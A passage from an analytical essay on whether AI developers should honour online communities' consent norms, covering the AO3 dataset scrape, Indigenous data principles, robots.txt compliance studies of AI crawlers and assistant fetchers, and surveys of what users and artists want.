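That comment appears in *Add community.lexicon.preference.ai lexicon* (ngerakines, 2026), where outside developers adopted a more detailed version on 25 April. It separates training from retrieval, from generating new content in a user's style, and from the numerical indexing that AI search uses, and it lets users make exceptions for a named organisation. The woman could refuse training in general but allow it for one hospital, which comes close to the illness forum's rule, except that she would have to know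 about the hospital in advance. One participant warned that developers might ignore such signals. He also wanted each post to carry its own preference, because other accounts often share posts without the right to decide for the author.

### The scrape of Archive of Our Own

AO3 had already tried to keep its stories out of training data. In December 2022 its parent body, the Organization for Transformative Works, asked Common Crawl to stop scraping the archive, according to the organization's *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*. It had also limited how fast programs could download pages, but it did not want to block search engines or responsible academic research. It told the US Copyright Office that authors should be able to opt out of training.

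In 2025 a Hugging Face user called nyuuzyou published a dataset of about 12.6 million works from AO3. The user had tried every work number from 1 to 63.2 million and kept what was publicly accessible, about one number in five. Each entry held the full text, the author's username and tags for characters, relationships and sexual content, according to *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*. In *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Dataset*, nyuuzyou called it "the most expensive dataset I've created so far".

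Hugging Face disabled access to the dataset after a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, but people had already downloaded it. Its page shows 2,244 downloads for a single month. *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Fanfiction Metadata Archive Dataset*, which describes some 13 million AO3 works but doesn't include the stories, was still online in April 2026. Its uploader, yrtsk, lists training generative language models among its purposes.

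The scrape missed stories that authors had restricted to registered users. According to Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, many authors then locked their work and advised others to do the same. An archive built for sharing became less open, which is the kind of harm that Nissenbaum's question about a setting's purposes is meant to identify. Fanlore gives no count of the locked stories, so the size of the loss is unclear.

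The dataset came down because of copyright law, and the fans' norm alone would probably not have been enough. Members of the illness forum also hold copyright in their posts, but most would never learn that someone had copied them. AO3's authors had millions of readers who could notice the copying, and an organization with lawyers.

### Indigenous data and the CARE principles

Some Indigenous peoples have turned similar expectations into formal rules. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and data specialists, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Under these principles, a people should benefit from data about its members, lands and culture, and should have authority over how others use it. Researchers have to show how their work supports that people and consider harms to the whole group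 as well as to individuals.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance wrote the CARE principles partly in response to the FAIR principles, which ask scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR makes sharing easier but does not address who has the power to decide what others share.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, shows how a community can set terms for the use of its language data. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori to record themselves reading sentences, and in ten days about 2,500 people contributed some 300 hours. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition and keeps them under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which treats it as the caretaker of the data and not its owner. Anyone who wants to use the recordings has to ask, and their project has to benefit Māori. When a US company offered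 to pay for recordings by the hour, Te Hiku refused.

In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, including 1,381 hours that OpenAI counted as Māori. Te Hiku asked where the recordings had come from and who had given OpenAI the right to use them. Te Hiku's licence protected the collection it had built, but not other recordings of the language already online.

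A speaker can agree to the use of her own voice, but she can't agree on behalf of everyone who speaks the language. New Zealand schools once punished Māori children for speaking their language, which is why many Māori don't want foreign companies to sell it back to them. Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim to collective consent than most online communities. The United Nations declaration of 2007 recognises their right to control their cultural heritage, and many have institutions that can speak for them. AO3's authors and the forum's patients have no such right or institutions, so CARE is better evidence that collective consent can work than that every community is entitled to it.

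### What a developer would have to do

A developer that accepted this view would start with the communities from which it takes the most text or the most sensitive text. It would read their rules and ask the moderators, who could ask members. How well moderators represent members is a separate problem. The effort of asking does not always grow with the amount of data. For AO3, the developer would need to write to only one organization to ask about all 12.6 million works.

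Some sources would require opt-in consent, meaning that the developer leaves the material out unless someone with a good claim to decide has agreed. Commenters on the Organization for Transformative Works' statement asked for this instead of the opt-out the organization had supported. One pointed out that many authors don't know about the scraping and others have died, so neither group can object.

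The case for opt-in depends on which mistake is worse. Let p be the share of silent authors who would object, H the harm to one of them from being included, and V what is lost by leaving out the work of one who would have agreed. Including everyone who is silent does more harm than leaving them all out when

pH > (1 − p)V

If 30 percent of people would object to their posts being used, opt-in is the better default only when the harm to someone who objects is more than about 2.3 times the value of a post from someone who doesn't. One post adds very little to a corpus of billions of documents, so its value is usually tiny, while the harm could be large for a story about illness or sex. For a shop's product page, the harm is close to zero, and opt-out makes more sense. The argument for opt-in is weaker for a whole category of pages, because the category's value may be much higher than a single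 page's. If developers left out every patient forum, their models might have less information about how people come off a drug in practice.

The developer would also remove posts on request. Bluesky's guidelines already require services built on its data to provide a way to delete content at a user's request, as commenters reminded the uploader of the two-million-post dataset. Deleting a post from a dataset is easy, but changing a model that has already learned from it is harder, so a realistic promise would cover only future training. That difficulty is another reason to ask before using sensitive material.

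Finally, a community might consent with conditions. Fans might want credit, patients might want their user names removed, and Te Hiku wants a benefit for Māori. A developer can credit an archive in its documentation or link to a story it retrieves for an answer. But it usually can't tell which authors influenced a particular sentence, so a promise to credit individuals for training would be hard to keep.

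### Attempts to write the conditions down

In June 2025, Creative Commons, the non-profit behind widely used licences for sharing creative work, announced CC signals, which were meant to let creators and the keepers of collections state what they wanted in return for AI use. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the draft conditions included money or in-kind support for creators, a contribution to the wider community that produced the work, and use only in open-source models. Creative Commons reported that its general counsel, Sarah Hinchliff Pearson, said at the launch that a single preference "is inconsequential in the machine age". Because developers could easily ignore one person's preference, the organization wanted many people to choose from a few shared conditions.

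Creative Commons first planned a test version of CC Signals for November 2025. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) reports that people it consulted consistently said signals without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power". The organization also decided against adding AI conditions to its existing licences, which cover only copyright and related rights. In some countries, training on the works is lawful whatever the licence requires. Some Creative Commons supporters see any control beyond copyright as a betrayal of open sharing, while others see it as essential. In November 2026 the organization met with other open-knowledge groups in Chicago to refine its first legal tool, and it now expects to release a test version in early 2027.

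Rajarshi Chowdhury's terms.txt proposal, from September 2026, relies more on technology. A crawler signs each request with a key that identifies its company and states what it wants the page for. The site's server compares this with its published terms, then sends the page, asks for payment or refuses. If it sends the page, it adds a signed receipt. The illness forum might publish these terms:

```text
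Path: /threads/
Unsigned: allow
Purpose: search allow use=reference
Purpose: research allow use=full
Purpose: train-ai deny
```

This separates the hospital's research from a chatbot company's training, which robots.txt can't do without naming each crawler. But the format can't require researchers to ask first or remove user names. The second line is also a problem because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests. The forum has to allow unsigned requests if it wants new patients to read it, so a scraper can get in by not signing. Chowdhury acknowledges that the system can't force a program to sign, check that a stated purpose is true or control what happens to a page afterwards. A contract would have to deal with that.

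Payment may also be a poor substitute for consent. Chowdhury's sample file sets a price of $0.002 per request for training, so all 12.6 million AO3 works would cost $25,200 if each took one request. The money would go to the site, and an author who objected to training would still have no say. The proposal is also still a prototype. It added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds to a signed request in laboratory tests, but Chowdhury has not tried it on real traffic.

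### Whether posting in public gives up the claim

The person who uploaded the 298 million Bluesky posts answered an imaginary critic with "Then don't post." People who publish something do accept that strangers may read it, link to it, criticise it and learn from it, and an author who wanted none of this should have kept it private.

The objection assumes that people who accept those uses have accepted all others. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains that in Nissenbaum's theory, being in a public place does not mean that "anything goes" with a person's information. The internet lawyer Neil Brown told 404 Media that European data protection law likewise does not make personal data "fair game" once someone has published it, though whether the law covers a particular dataset depends on who collected it and where.

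People can waive a claim only if they have some idea of what they are giving up. A fan who posted a story in 2010 could not have foreseen a chatbot that writes in the style of fan fiction. The objection is stronger for someone who posts today after reading about the AO3 scrape. But even she may have accepted only that scraping is likely, as someone who walks home at night accepts a risk of robbery without agreeing to be robbed. If everyone took the advice not to post, developers would lose the text too.

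### Whether outsiders are bound by a norm they never accepted

A group can't make rules for the rest of the world just by agreeing on them. If AO3's authors decided that nobody may criticise their stories, a reviewer would have no duty to stay silent. Developers also have their own customs. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* describes a clash between an AI culture where people commonly take whatever they can read and social networks where consent is a central norm. A developer might fairly ask why the networks' norm should apply to AI developers.

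If a norm binds only those who agreed to it, the developer's custom that "anything readable may be copied" also fails to bind authors, who never accepted it. The two sides then need reasons that don't depend on membership, and Nissenbaum's three questions are one way to find them. A ban on criticism fails this test because it damages free speech and protects only the authors' pride. The forum's rule about asking first does much better, since it protects sick people from exposure and keeps them talking to each other.

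On this account, the developer's duty comes from general principles it probably already accepts, such as not exposing people to harm for little gain. The developer learns from the community's norm what its members expected and what would hurt them. Similarly, a visitor who has never joined a religion still takes off his shoes in its temple once he sees the row of shoes at the door. The visitor and the developer can each refuse if they have a good enough reason, but never having agreed to the rule is not enough.

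## Whether crawlers obey the wishes sites already state

A developer that ignores a Disallow line is unlikely to look for a forum's unwritten customs. Published signals also work only if crawlers follow them. When researchers tested the crawlers that large AI companies use to collect training data, most obeyed robots.txt. The programs that open pages for an assistant's users obeyed it much less often, and some falsely identify themselves as a person's browser.

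### The Duke experiment

Kim and colleagues studied server logs of about 3.9 million requests to 36 websites at Duke University. They identified 130 bots by the names declared in the user-agent header, the line of a request where a program identifies itself.

On one of the sites, the team also replaced a permissive robots.txt with three stricter versions, one after another, for two weeks each. The mildest specified a 30-second delay between requests. The next disallowed crawling on all but one part of the site, and the strictest disallowed it everywhere.

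Kim and colleagues measured compliance as the share of a bot's requests that respected the rule. When the rule barred bots from the whole site, only requests for robots.txt itself counted as compliant, since a crawler has to read that file to find the rule. A crawler that checks the file once a day for two weeks and also takes three pages makes 17 requests, 14 of them allowed, so its compliance is 82 percent. One that reads the file once and then takes 99 pages scores 1 percent.

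Bots complied less as the rules became stricter. Some of that drop may have little to do with willingness, because a bot that visits once an hour meets a 30-second delay even if it never reads the rule. Compliance also depended on the type of bot. AI search crawlers, which build the indexes behind AI search services, were among those that rarely checked robots.txt. A crawler that doesn't read the file can't respond to a new rule, even if its owner has promised to comply.

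Any program can put any name in the user-agent header, so the team also checked for spoofing, in which a scraper uses another bot's name. If nearly all of a bot's traffic came from one network, they treated requests under the same name from other networks as possibly spoofed. This avoids blaming a well-behaved crawler for an impostor's requests, but it misses impostors running on rented servers in the same network as the real crawler.

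### Test sites that refused everyone

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, built two small websites to see which AI crawlers would stay out. One barred all crawlers with a wildcard rule, and the other barred the AI crawlers by name. The team linked to both from other pages and waited from September 2024 to March 2025.

Nine AI crawlers visited the researchers' test pages unprompted. Seven obeyed robots.txt: GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot, Amazonbot, Applebot, Meta-ExternalAgent and OpenAI's search crawler. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but took the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, and the researchers could not explain why, since they had not asked ChatGPT to visit. Most of the artists they surveyed did not trust AI companies to respect robots.txt, but the best-known training crawlers obeyed it.

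In November 2024 the team also asked assistants to open the sites. OpenAI's and Meta's own fetchers read robots.txt and stayed out. The team then tried third-party apps from ChatGPT's store and found 23 separate crawlers behind them. Only one read and obeyed the file. Twenty never requested it, one usually didn't, and one requested it incorrectly because of a bug.

Much of the difference between the two studies comes from which bots they saw and how they scored them. Six of the seven obedient crawlers belong to organisations that promise in their documentation to follow robots.txt. Duke's 130 bots included many kinds of scraper whose operators made no such promise. Liu and colleagues also gave each crawler a simple verdict, so the imaginary crawler with 82 percent compliance at Duke would have failed their test because it took three pages from a closed site.

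The test sites were also tiny and new, so the companies running the crawlers lost little by not crawling them. They have more to gain from crawling a large forum full of first-hand accounts. Still, the companies did not know their crawlers were being tested, and the result matches what they say about them. An operator who closes the illness forum to GPTBot and ClaudeBot can reasonably expect both to stay away.

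A site operator can also make a mistake in the file. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues collected 582,281 robots.txt files in April 2024 and found 74, including Weather.com's, that tried to block AI bots with "Disallow: *" instead of "Disallow: /". A widely used parser treats that line as permission to fetch everything, so a crawler using it could take the whole site while complying with the file as parsed.

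### When a person asks for the page

AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to user-triggered fetchers. According to PPC Land, OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User would follow the file on 9 December 2025. Perplexity says its fetcher, Perplexity-User, generally ignores the file. Both companies cite the fact that a person starts the request. Google took the same position for a new fetcher, Google-Agent, in March 2026. Anthropic, however, confirmed in February 2026 that all three of its bots, including Claude-User, respect robots.txt.

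Google's exemption is older than AI assistants. According to Liu and colleagues, Google has long held that robots.txt does not apply to programs a user controls, such as those that fetch feeds people have subscribed to. Nobody expects an ordinary browser to read robots.txt before it opens a link, and a patient who pastes the address of a forum thread into ChatGPT could have opened the thread herself. If she is blind or reads little English, an assistant may be her only practical way to read it.

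The comparison with a browser is weaker after the page has been fetched. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested the search tools that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google offer to programmers. They put a different code on every test page to tell whether an answer came from a new visit or a stored copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all used a page they had fetched for one customer to answer another customer's question. A person's request is a good reason to open the page for that person, but a weaker reason to keep the page and use it for strangers. Storing a copy spares the site repeated visits, which helps an operator worried about load but not a member who objects to strangers hearing her story.

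### How assistants behaved in tests

In July 2026, Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* tested 12 assistants on a small live website. Each assistant received two addresses that appeared nowhere else, one that robots.txt blocked and one that it didn't. Each page had its own reference number. The testers pasted the addresses into the chat, asked for a summary and the number, and watched the server log.

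Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Mistral, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen, ERNIE and Kimi all fetched the closed page. Only ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not, although the policies of ChatGPT's and Perplexity's owners would have allowed it. But the testers ran a single round on one site, so an assistant that obeys only half the time would have had an even chance of passing.

Earlier tests of ChatGPT-User had mixed results. It obeyed robots.txt when Liu and colleagues tested it in November 2024. On 28 March 2025, Cui and colleagues asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in a directory they had closed to it. Their log recorded requests for robots.txt and then the closed page within the same second. OpenAI still promised at the time that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt, so the second request breached its own policy.

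In May 2024, Cui and colleagues had also tested this less directly, by asking ChatGPT 20 questions about current prices and rankings on each of five websites that refused ChatGPT-User. It answered between 36 and 60 percent correctly. They treat this as proof that the fetcher had visited the sites, but ChatGPT could have found a price or a film ranking in a search engine's index or on another website, so the log from March 2025 is much better evidence.

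In the autumn of 2026, Chen and colleagues saw no request for robots.txt from ChatGPT-User. They conclude that OpenAI does not honor the file, but their test does not establish this. Their sites allowed every crawler on every page, so ChatGPT-User had no restriction to obey, and OpenAI could have read the file through another of its crawlers. Claude-User, by contrast, had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9 percent of its page requests, which shows that checking the file is practical for a program that answers people's questions in real time.

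| Fetcher | Company's policy | July 2026 test | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | robots.txt may not apply | Stayed out | Stayed out for Liu and colleagues in 2024, fetched a closed page for Cui and colleagues in 2025 |
| Perplexity-User | Generally ignores robots.txt | Stayed out | Cloudflare accused Perplexity of evading refusals in 2025 |
| Gemini's fetcher | Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt | Fetched the closed page | Not covered in the robots.txt test by Chen and colleagues |
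| Claude-User | Follows robots.txt | Stayed out | Regularly read the file for Chen and colleagues |

OpenAI may have changed its software between these tests, or its products may behave differently from one another. Search Engine World used the consumer app, while Chen and colleagues used the version for programmers.

### TollBit's and ScalePost's figures

TollBit, which tracks bots for publishers, produces some of the most widely quoted figures from live websites. The site hosting its *State of the Bots* (2026) also advertises a paywall for bots and licensed access for AI companies, so TollBit gains customers when publishers decide that robots.txt is not enough. Its counts may still be accurate, but the way TollBit defines them matters.

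A report on AI bot scraping covers the first half of 2026. Its data come from 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports that about 15 percent of identified AI page fetchers accessed pages that European sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot (the crawler of the search company You.com) each did so on nearly half of the European sites that named them in robots.txt.

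TollBit counts every request for a page that robots.txt disallows as a bypass, whatever the bot's owner has said about obeying the file. A visit by ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI has openly exempted from robots.txt, counts the same as a visit by a crawler whose owner promised to obey it. The figure is useful to an operator who wants to know whether a Disallow line keeps bots away, but it does not show how often companies break their promises.

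Counting sites also makes rare lapses look common. Suppose users' requests give a fetcher 60 occasions over six months to open disallowed pages on a typical site, and it ignores robots.txt 1 percent of the time. The chance that it bypasses the file at least once on that site is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45 percent. "Nearly half of sites" could therefore describe a fetcher that obeys 99 percent of the time, or one that never reads the file and has visited only half of the sites. The published reports don't give the number of attempts, so readers can't tell which is true.

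A low count of violations can also mislead because, as PPC Land points out, a fetcher cannot violate a rule on a site that has not set one. Only 9 percent of the European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26 percent in North America, so it has had fewer chances to violate a rule in Europe.

TollBit also found that bots ignored robots.txt rules on the median European site nearly three times as often as in North America. Its co-founder suggests this is because AI companies want text in more languages. But the European sample includes only publishers that work with TollBit, and Cloudflare and the security company DataDome told Digiday that they see no comparable gap in their own data on bot traffic. Their data cover the volume of visits, so they don't contradict TollBit's figure for ignored rules, but they give some reason to doubt that bots treat Europe differently.

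TollBit's reports don't establish whether compliance is getting better or worse, because their figures cover different bots and regions and may be percentages of different totals. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26 percent of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. For late 2025, TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* gives about 30 percent on average and 42 percent for ChatGPT-User, while Wired gave 13 percent for the last quarter of 2025. The 15 percent figure for 2026 concerns page fetchers on European sites.

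The share of requests made for robots.txt does not measure compliance, though some people quote a figure from ScalePost, a content-licensing company, as if it did. ScalePost found that only 0.15 percent of the requests it counted were for the file. RFC 9309 lets a crawler reuse its copy for up to 24 hours, so a crawler that reads the file each morning and then fetches 700 permitted pages makes about 0.14 percent of its requests for robots.txt and breaks no rule. In the log from March 2025, ChatGPT-User requested the file once and a forbidden page once, so its share was 50 percent even though it disobeyed.

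To measure compliance, ScalePost would have to compare each page request with the rules that applied to that bot on that site. The Duke team could use the share of requests that were for robots.txt because they had disallowed crawling of the whole site, so every other request broke the rule.

### Crawlers that hide who they are

All these figures depend on identifying the crawler. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher for Grok presents itself as an ordinary browser on a Mac. It sent a median of six requests per question, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks over the study. Of 100 requests the team checked by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies. Most of the rest would look like people reading the page at home in a normal server log.

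Search Engine World saw the same disguise in July, when one question to Grok brought visits from 17 IP addresses in countries including France, Mexico and Chile. Kimi, an assistant from the Chinese company Moonshot, used ten addresses and claimed to run on a version of Windows that does not exist. Microsoft's Copilot had Diffbot, a scraping company, fetch the page while identifying itself as a Linux browser, so the illness forum's operator would not have found such a visit by searching the log for Microsoft's bots.

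The testers could identify these visitors only because each had received a secret address. This method doesn't work for a training crawler, which chooses its own pages and doesn't visit in response to a question. If a company ran an undeclared training crawler through home internet connections, a site's operator would have no obvious way to connect it with the company. The good results for GPTBot and ClaudeBot cover only the crawlers that OpenAI and Anthropic declare, and nobody can prove from a log that a company has no others. The leaked list of sites that Meta was said to scrape attracted so much attention partly because outsiders have little other evidence.

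Cloudflare made the best-known accusation of this kind in August 2025. According to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare said that when sites barred Perplexity's declared crawler, Perplexity fetched their pages under undeclared names and from changing networks. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for its own, and that opening a page for a user isn't crawling. Cloudflare sees traffic across millions of sites, so it is well placed to notice such a pattern, but it also sells protection against bots. Perplexity's good behavior in July 2026 doesn't settle the dispute, because the testers looked at one visit almost a year after the accusation.

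According to *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), a fifth to a quarter of sites refuse an AI agent that identifies itself. A company that disguises its fetcher avoids those refusals, so blocking by name mostly shuts out companies that were willing to identify themselves.

Cloudflare has nevertheless moved more of its controls from robots.txt to the network, where it can block any bot it recognises. Since 15 September 2026, it has by default blocked training crawlers and user-triggered fetchers from pages with advertisements on sites new to its service. This helps publishers more than patients, since the illness forum probably has no advertisements. The blocking also still depends on telling a disguised bot from a person.

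### Copies from other sources

A developer can also obey every robots.txt file and still train on the same pages by getting them from a supplier. Some companies crawl the web and sell the results. The forum's log would show the supplier's crawler or what looked like an ordinary browser, but not the eventual buyer. Even if the log correctly showed that GPTBot had obeyed the forum's robots.txt, the woman couldn't tell from it whether OpenAI had bought her post.

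Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeyed robots.txt in the test by Liu and colleagues, but many site operators block an AI developer's crawler and forget to block CCBot. Cui and colleagues found 1,583 domains, including the academic publisher Elsevier's, that completely blocked GPTBot but gave CCBot full access.

Cui and colleagues then looked at about 100 domains whose written terms forbid AI training. Of these, 43 fully blocked GPTBot and only 20 fully blocked CCBot. The team also searched FineWeb, a popular training dataset built from Common Crawl, for pages from 108 domains with such terms, and found 197,151 pages from 75 of them. In many of these cases no crawler had broken a robots.txt rule, but nobody who built or filtered the dataset had acted on the owners' written terms. The illness forum is in the same position, because its members have a clear rule but its operator may never have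 heard of CCBot.

### Pages collected before the refusal

Even when a site refuses every relevant crawler, the refusal applies only from the date the site posts it. Among the popular sites that Cui and colleagues followed, half of those that eventually listed GPTBot did so within 27 days of its announcement. For anthropic-ai, a name that Anthropic had not documented, the median was 209 days. Anything a crawler took before a site refused it was open at the time, and a server log from today will not show the visit.

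Cui and colleagues tried to find such material inside the models. They took 1,796 sentences from older articles on 14 sites, mostly local news and magazines, that refused the main AI bots. They gave each model the sentence before each one and asked it to produce the sentence that followed from memory. Gemini 1.0 Pro came close to the original 112 times and Claude 3 Haiku 95 times.

These matches are poor evidence that anyone ignored a refusal. The prompts for these models included words from the missing sentence, so a model might sometimes have arranged them correctly without having seen the article. Cui and colleagues found no false matches when they tested their method on an open model whose training data they knew, but that version of the test did not include the words in a prompt. The articles also date from before 10 May 2023, about three months before OpenAI announced GPTBot. If the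 models did memorise them, the developers may well have collected the pages while the sites were still open to crawlers. Cui and colleagues add that a licence or a data vendor could explain a match.

An assistant's answers can also take time to reflect a refusal or a deletion. After Chen and colleagues changed a test page, OpenAI's tool began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, though many of its answers were still out of date. Anthropic's and xAI's tools kept giving the old version for a day or more. On public homepages that change often, 7 percent of the answers from Anthropic's tool came from a copy more than a week old. If the woman deletes her story tonight, an assistant that opened it this morning may still repeat it to someone tomorrow, and the forum's log will show no further visit.

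## Whether a developer can tell what a community wants

A developer can follow a Disallow line without knowing why the operator wrote it. To honor an unwritten norm, it first has to find out what the norm is, and it may not be able to. Members disagree, moderators may not speak for them, and most members have never said anything about AI training. A developer going beyond published signals would then be guessing, and it might well guess in its own favor.

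Surveys of artists and social media users support much of this objection. They also suggest that the lack of a refusal is poor evidence of what people want.

### Artists who wanted to refuse but hadn't

Besides running their test sites, Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online. They recruited participants through artists' social circles, professional networks and chat groups, and asked them to pass the survey on. Two thirds of the respondents considered themselves professionals, and 87 percent earned money from their art.

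Of the 203 artists, 119 (59 percent) had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75 percent of these 119 said they would be likely or very likely to use it, although 77 percent doubted that AI companies would obey it. Of the 38 artists who already knew about the file and had their own websites, 27 had not used it there, most often because they didn't know how, and nine had no control over the file.

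The survey probably overstates how many artists object. Most respondents had already taken action against AI, and 71 percent of those had used Glaze, which members of the survey's research team built to protect artwork. These respondents are likely to be more worried about AI than other artists.

The team also examined 1,182 websites listed by two US artists' associations. Squarespace, which hosts many of them, lets users refuse AI crawlers in robots.txt with a single switch. Only 49 of the 293 artists who used Squarespace, or 17 percent, had turned it on.

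In the survey, 75 of every 100 artists would refuse if they understood the option. If the same is true of Squarespace artists, of whom 17 in 100 have refused, the other 58 own about 70 percent of the 83 sites without a refusal. If only 40 in 100 would refuse, the remaining 23 own 28 percent of those sites. On either assumption, a developer that took silence as agreement would be wrong about at least a quarter of the sites without a refusal.

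On some other hosts, artists can't choose which crawlers to disallow. Carbonmade disallows GPTBot and CCBot on every artist's site, while ArtStation's robots.txt doesn't disallow any AI crawlers. But ArtStation makes automated visitors pass a test similar to a captcha, and its terms promise not to license users' work for training generative AI. A developer that read only the robots.txt files would think ArtStation's artists were more willing than Carbonmade's to have their work used for training, even though the companies chose the rules.

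### When the host writes the refusal

Lawenda's crawl of national domains found that many opt-outs came from vendors' defaults, and Cloudflare now writes opt-out rules for its customers too. Cloudflare (2025) reports that more than 3.8 million domains used its earlier service for refusing training through robots.txt in September 2025.

In August 2026 Cloudflare announced a replacement, Bot Preference Sync. Lee explains in *Say it once* that site owners use Cloudflare's dashboard to choose separate policies for search, training, and agents that fetch pages for a user. Cloudflare then adds matching rules above anything already in the site's robots.txt, or creates the file if there isn't one. The aim is to keep the file consistent with what Cloudflare blocks, because some crawlers treat a mismatch as a reason to disregard the owner's preference.

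The sync is on by default for new customers, but this doesn't mean they all refuse training. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that Cloudflare planned in July to block training crawlers and user-triggered fetchers by default on pages with ads, on every new domain from 15 September. It narrowed the default in August. According to Lee, a new customer who selects "I monetize from pages with ads on this domain" now starts with training disallowed, and other new customers start with no blocks.

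A refusal on a new site may therefore mean only that its owner answered a question about advertising. The owner might well object to training too, but a developer can't tell from the file whether she considered it.

Rijo reports that 17 percent of sites on Cloudflare block AI training and under 1 percent block search. This suggests that owners who block training don't object to bots in general. But a default setting that blocks only training would produce the same pattern, and the percentages don't show how many owners made the choice themselves.

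In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (November 2026), Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues found a similar gap among start-ups that Cloudflare's defaults could not explain. They randomly sampled 600 websites of business-software and financial-technology companies backed by the investor Y Combinator, and could determine the rules on 569. Eighteen (3.2 percent) blocked at least one training crawler, and three (0.5 percent) blocked an AI search crawler. None of the training blocks were in a Cloudflare-managed section of robots.txt.

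In 15 of the 18 files, the rule named the training crawler it blocked, but Mehri and colleagues warn that the name may have come from a template. A site can also name a crawler without blocking it. GPTBot had its own rules in 98 files, but only 11 sites blocked it from any of the six pages tested. In total, 102 sites named at least one AI crawler and 467 (82.1 percent) named none. Start-ups want customers to find them, so these low figures are weak evidence of what patients or artists want.

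Site owners who don't block AI training may not welcome it. Cloudflare argues that small sites faced a "Faustian bargain" in which they had to accept training to stay visible in search. This overstates the problem for Gemini, because the Google-Extended token lets sites opt out of Gemini training without affecting their place in search. But an owner who had never heard of the token might still have believed she had to accept training.

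The sync also conveys little about a community's conditions. Manic (2026) notes in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point* that the sync's three settings cannot express a different policy for each crawler. If the illness forum wanted to admit a hospital's crawler and refuse all others, its operator would have to turn the sync off and write robots.txt herself.

### What members say about the use of their posts

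Most surveys of social media users are about academic research, not AI training. For *When research is the context*, Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak surveyed 403 American Reddit users in September 2020. Each respondent read 35 short scenarios and rated how appropriate each use of data was on a scale from 0 to 100. The scenarios differed in who collected the data, what they took, why they wanted it and whether they told the users.

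Consent mattered more than any other factor across Reddit and the two other kinds of platform in the study. Compared with telling Reddit users afterwards, asking them first raised the rating by about six points, and never telling them lowered it by about five. Technology companies scored 55.4, close to advertisers at 55.9 and below psychology researchers at 60.2.

The survey also supports the objection that members disagree. The average rating was 56.5, but respondents' individual averages had a standard deviation of 24 points, more than twice the 11-point gap between asking first and never telling. A developer could conclude that Reddit users generally prefer to be asked, but could not predict a particular user's answer.

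A single person may also agree to the use of some posts and not others. Participants in *Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data* (2019) judged a third of their publicly available data inappropriate to share with researchers. This counts against treating all public data as available, although the participants found most of theirs acceptable to share.

For *Trust and Friction*, Hwang, Nanayakkara and Shvartzshnaider (2025) interviewed 23 fediverse users, 14 of them administrators, and found that expectations differed between servers. Members of servers for academics and technology workers often wanted their posts to reach as many relevant people as possible. Other servers tried to limit the reach of posts to protect members from harassment. A developer that applied one norm to the whole fediverse would misjudge what some servers want.

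The interviews also suggest that specific wording is better evidence of a community's wishes than standard text. In a sample of 803 servers, 82 percent used Mastodon's automatically generated privacy policy, and some administrators didn't realise they had one. Interviewees took the community rules much more seriously. One joined a server because its rules described forbidden behavior in detail, which suggested that the administrators cared. None of this shows how members feel about AI training.

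### Whether moderators can speak for members

Reading a forum's discussions may give a developer the wrong idea of what its members want. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, collected 439 survey responses from members of 12 political communities on Reddit. People who thought they held a minority opinion kept silent 72.1 percent of the time and were half as likely to post as those who thought most members agreed with them.

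Suppose 60 percent of the forum's members object to AI training and 40 percent would accept it, and everyone knows which side is larger. If 56 percent of the majority and 28 percent of the minority speak up, about a quarter of the opinions in the thread will favor training, and the forum will look much more united to a developer than it is. The effect could be weaker on a forum where AI is a less heated subject than politics, but it is still a good reason to prefer a private ballot to a count of critical posts.

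A developer can ask moderators what a community wants when its discussions don't make that clear. Most of the people Hwang and colleagues interviewed trusted their administrators, often because they knew them or could contact them. But one member reported that an administrator had signed members up to a marketing service without their consent, and left the server. Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, found that Reddit users spoke more favorably of moderators who had been active members before and during their time in the role. A developer could reasonably give more weight to such moderators' views, but their popularity doesn't authorize them to license other people's posts.

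If the moderators hold a vote, turnout is a problem because the people who vote may not represent the whole community. *Community Archetypes* (2023) placed surveys in Reddit communities, where moderators sometimes pinned them to the top of the page, and cautioned that the people who chose to respond might not represent each community's users.

The company that runs a large platform may have given permission without consulting the moderators. *PETLP* (2025) quotes policies under which Reddit licenses public posts to makers of language models and forbids training on its content without permission. A developer with such a licence has Reddit's consent but still doesn't know what the members of a patients' community want.

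### One forum under four decision rules

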